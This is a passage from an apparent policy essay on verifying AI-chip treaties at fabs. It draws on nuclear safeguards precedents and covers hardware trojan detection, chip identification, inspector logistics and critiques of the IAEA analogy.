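| 10,000 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 95% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 5% |

Teardowns can therefore catch a maker that alters a tenth of its output, and electrical tests can catch much smaller frauds, though only of certain kinds. Neither would find as few as 16 chips, the threshold in the draft treaty.

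Chips have one advantage over other countable items. A fab prints their circuits through masks, which work like photographic negatives, so all dies from the same set of masks should share one design. Tearing down one chip therefore reveals a lot about the others made with that set. But as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out, a fab could use a separate mask for a small part of a batch, and destructive checks cover very few chips. Inspectors would benefit from keeping an inventory of the masks, which are far fewer than the chips. The inventory would not reveal changes the maker later made through firmware.

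Which chips inspectors check matters as much as how many. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes inspecting random samples of chips by unique identifier, in some cases soon after production. As at Rokkasho, the maker should declare its list of identifiers before it learns which chips the inspectors will check.

The tested chip must also be the one that later goes into service. Huang found that memory cards labelled with the same brand and capacity contained very different chips, so a printed serial number is weak evidence of a chip's identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests identifying each chip by a secret key stored in it or by a fingerprint derived from tiny manufacturing differences, and estimates that development would take one to three years. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on seals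 and cameras between the laboratory and the data centre.

Hidden circuits are the hardest thing to find. They would matter if an agreement required chips to report their location or limit their own use, because a maker could add a circuit that switches the feature off. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect fab inspections to catch chips that lack an agreed mechanism, which is easier than catching chips whose mechanism has been sabotaged. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), measuring a chip's emissions typically reveals added circuits only if they make up at least a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so millions more could be added without being detected. Huang adds that most forms of inspection, including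 electron microscopy, can't detect some changes to the chemical treatment of transistors.

### Inspectors and instruments in a working fab

A laboratory sees only the chips that reach it. Inspectors also need the counters at the edge of the production floor, and someone has to check from time to time that these cover every exit. Rokkasho offers a partial answer to most of the difficulties this creates:

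| Problem at a fab | Practice at Rokkasho | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design files and process records are secret | Sensitive documents stay on site under joint seals | Inspectors remember what they read |
| A foreign computer could disrupt production | The inspectors' network is separate from the plant's controls | Much of the useful data comes from the plant's own systems |
| The maker could fit its declaration to the inspectors' results | The operator declares first | The maker already knows its own sensors' readings |
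| The building is already finished | Inspectors receive copies of the operator's signals | Proving that the original signals are true |
| Each side suspects the other's devices | Outside specialists look for weaknesses | Rivals may not agree on a specialist |

What inspectors remember is a bigger problem at a fab than at a reprocessing plant. A process engineer could learn part of a chipmaker's secret sequence of production steps by seeing where the machines stand. A contract manufacturer also holds its customers' designs, so it would need their consent to inspections too. The people best qualified to inspect a fab are also the people a competitor would most like to hire. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers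 may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chip engineers probably earn less, but inspectors would face a similar temptation to leave for industry. The best protection is to give inspectors few reasons to enter the production floor.

Cleanrooms are another reason to keep inspectors and their equipment outside. A speck of dust can ruin a die, so staff wear full-body suits and clean whatever they bring in. An inspector's camera or cable would have to meet the same standard, and the maker could fairly object to materials that give off vapours. A dishonest maker could also use the risk of contamination as a plausible excuse for delay, much as a nuclear plant operator could by reporting radioactive contamination. Keeping the counters at the boundary would avoid most of these disputes.

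Fitting equipment into a finished building was slow and expensive at Tokai. It would also be expensive in a fab, because of lost production rather than radiation. Fabs run day and night, and one that makes 45,000 wafers a month finishes about 1,500 a day, so its owner would fight any installation that stopped the line. It would be cheaper to copy data from the plant's own system for tracking carriers, as inspectors at Rokkasho do with signals from 80 vessels. Inspectors would then need independent counts at the plant's boundary to expose a false record. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect, and chipmakers could get the same kind of advice before building new fabs.

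Inspectors may distrust even their own equipment, because any camera or data logger contains chips, and some may come from the country under inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors buy from suppliers they trust, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers. These measures protect the inspectors but don't address the host's concern that a device might contain a hidden transmitter. Simple instruments built from older chips with larger features would be easier for both sides to examine. Nobody has yet shown that two rival governments would accept the same device inside a leading fab.

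Governments have made their own companies accept permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector on site. Accepting a foreign inspector in a fab would be a much larger concession.

### Could inspections begin within a year?

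*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as highly feasible in less than a year. By "high" feasibility, they mean that they know of no major technical obstacle. They assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

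The figure looks short even compared with their estimate of up to two years for monitoring the perimeter and gates of data centres, which should be simpler than monitoring a fab. The claim in MIRI's *Summary* of their work that inspectors could start "almost immediately" is about counting chips in data centres.

Rokkasho suggests a much longer wait, but Tokai is a fairer comparison because that plant was already running when the IAEA began its improvement plan in 1987. The work at Tokai still took about a decade. At Rokkasho, about 16 years passed between the start of the LASCAR forum's planning in 1988 and the opening of the joint laboratory in December 2004, but the inspectors had to wait for the operator to build the plant.

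However, most of that time went into measuring plutonium in tanks and pipes. Cameras and item counts need far less development. At West Valley in 1969, inspectors started with little more than notebooks and the operator's instruments. The best precedent is the 1987 missile treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk under the treaty. They arrived in the summer of 1988, about half a year after the two governments signed it.

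A year therefore seems long enough to station inspectors at willing fabs, install ordinary cameras, and audit wafers and chips. It seems too short to produce instruments that rival states can both trust, or to set up a laboratory that can confirm a chip's whole design. Early inspectors would depend largely on the plant's own records, as inspectors did at West Valley.

Staffing would be manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Keeping two inspectors at each of them around the clock would take about 220 people, if each worked 200 days a year. That is roughly twice as many as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has, at about 100 inspectors. Covering memory and packaging plants too would take more inspectors.

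Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a new organisation instead continuously monitor power grids, cloud services and semiconductor exports. They based the proposal on a database of inspection rules from 33 arms-control treaties. Unusual data would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would help against smuggling, but export data can't reveal chips that a country makes and keeps at home. If a country has its own supply chain, inspectors would have to be in the fab from the start. None of these proposals reports a trial in a working fab.

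### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear controls are a poor model for AI because every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such ingredient for governments to control. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls, and the few companies that dominate production will not do so forever. Better algorithms can also make up for a lack of chips.

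Scher and colleagues, who want to control chips, say that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, which strengthens this objection. To stay equally strict, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a chip plant.

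Horowitz and Kahn also observe that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The IAEA can base its 8-kilogram threshold on what a bomb requires. A country's sixteenth chip brings no similar change in its position, so negotiators would have to choose a threshold for chips and defend their choice.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the IAEA's credibility rests on physical measurements and AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to measure. This is a serious objection to inspecting AI models, but a weaker one to inspecting fabs, because chips are physical objects, like fuel rods. However, even a perfect count of the chips would not show what people do with them.

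Other critics doubt that governments would agree to any of this. Stewart argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible, and that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop in *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that major powers had never agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and could not replace. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist.

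The defenders reply that chips are in some ways easier to check. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, writes that there is only one TSMC and one ASML, but nine nuclear powers. This compares companies with countries. Comparing plants supports Brundage's point even more strongly, since there are fewer than 20 cutting-edge fabs and the IAEA works at more than 1,300 facilities. The advantage will shrink as other countries build fabs, but the number of advanced fabs would have to grow many times over to exceed the number of nuclear sites.

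Baker's defence is more careful. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. With enough preparation, Baker argues, the secrecy, cost and legal barriers to verifying AI rules would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. This argument is about verifying rules on AI training through mechanisms built into chips, so it doesn't show that a fab's secrets are equally manageable. Baker also expects states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider AI a lower priority.

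The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Horowitz and Kahn doubt, with good reason, that controlling chips would control AI. Whether inspectors can verify a declared number of chips is a narrower question, and the differences between AI and bombs matter less to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, found that authors use the comparison for several purposes that don't depend on similarity. Declaring before inspection is a good example, because it works whatever the inspectors are counting.

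Even if verification succeeded, governments would still have to decide what to do about a violation. The IAEA inspects with the consent of states and can't punish them. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, recalls that Russia's support protected Syria from stronger measures in the UN Security Council after inspectors found it in breach of the chemical-weapons ban. Brundage, who favours an IAEA for AI, wrote during the bombing of Iran that it was happening even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions about the country.
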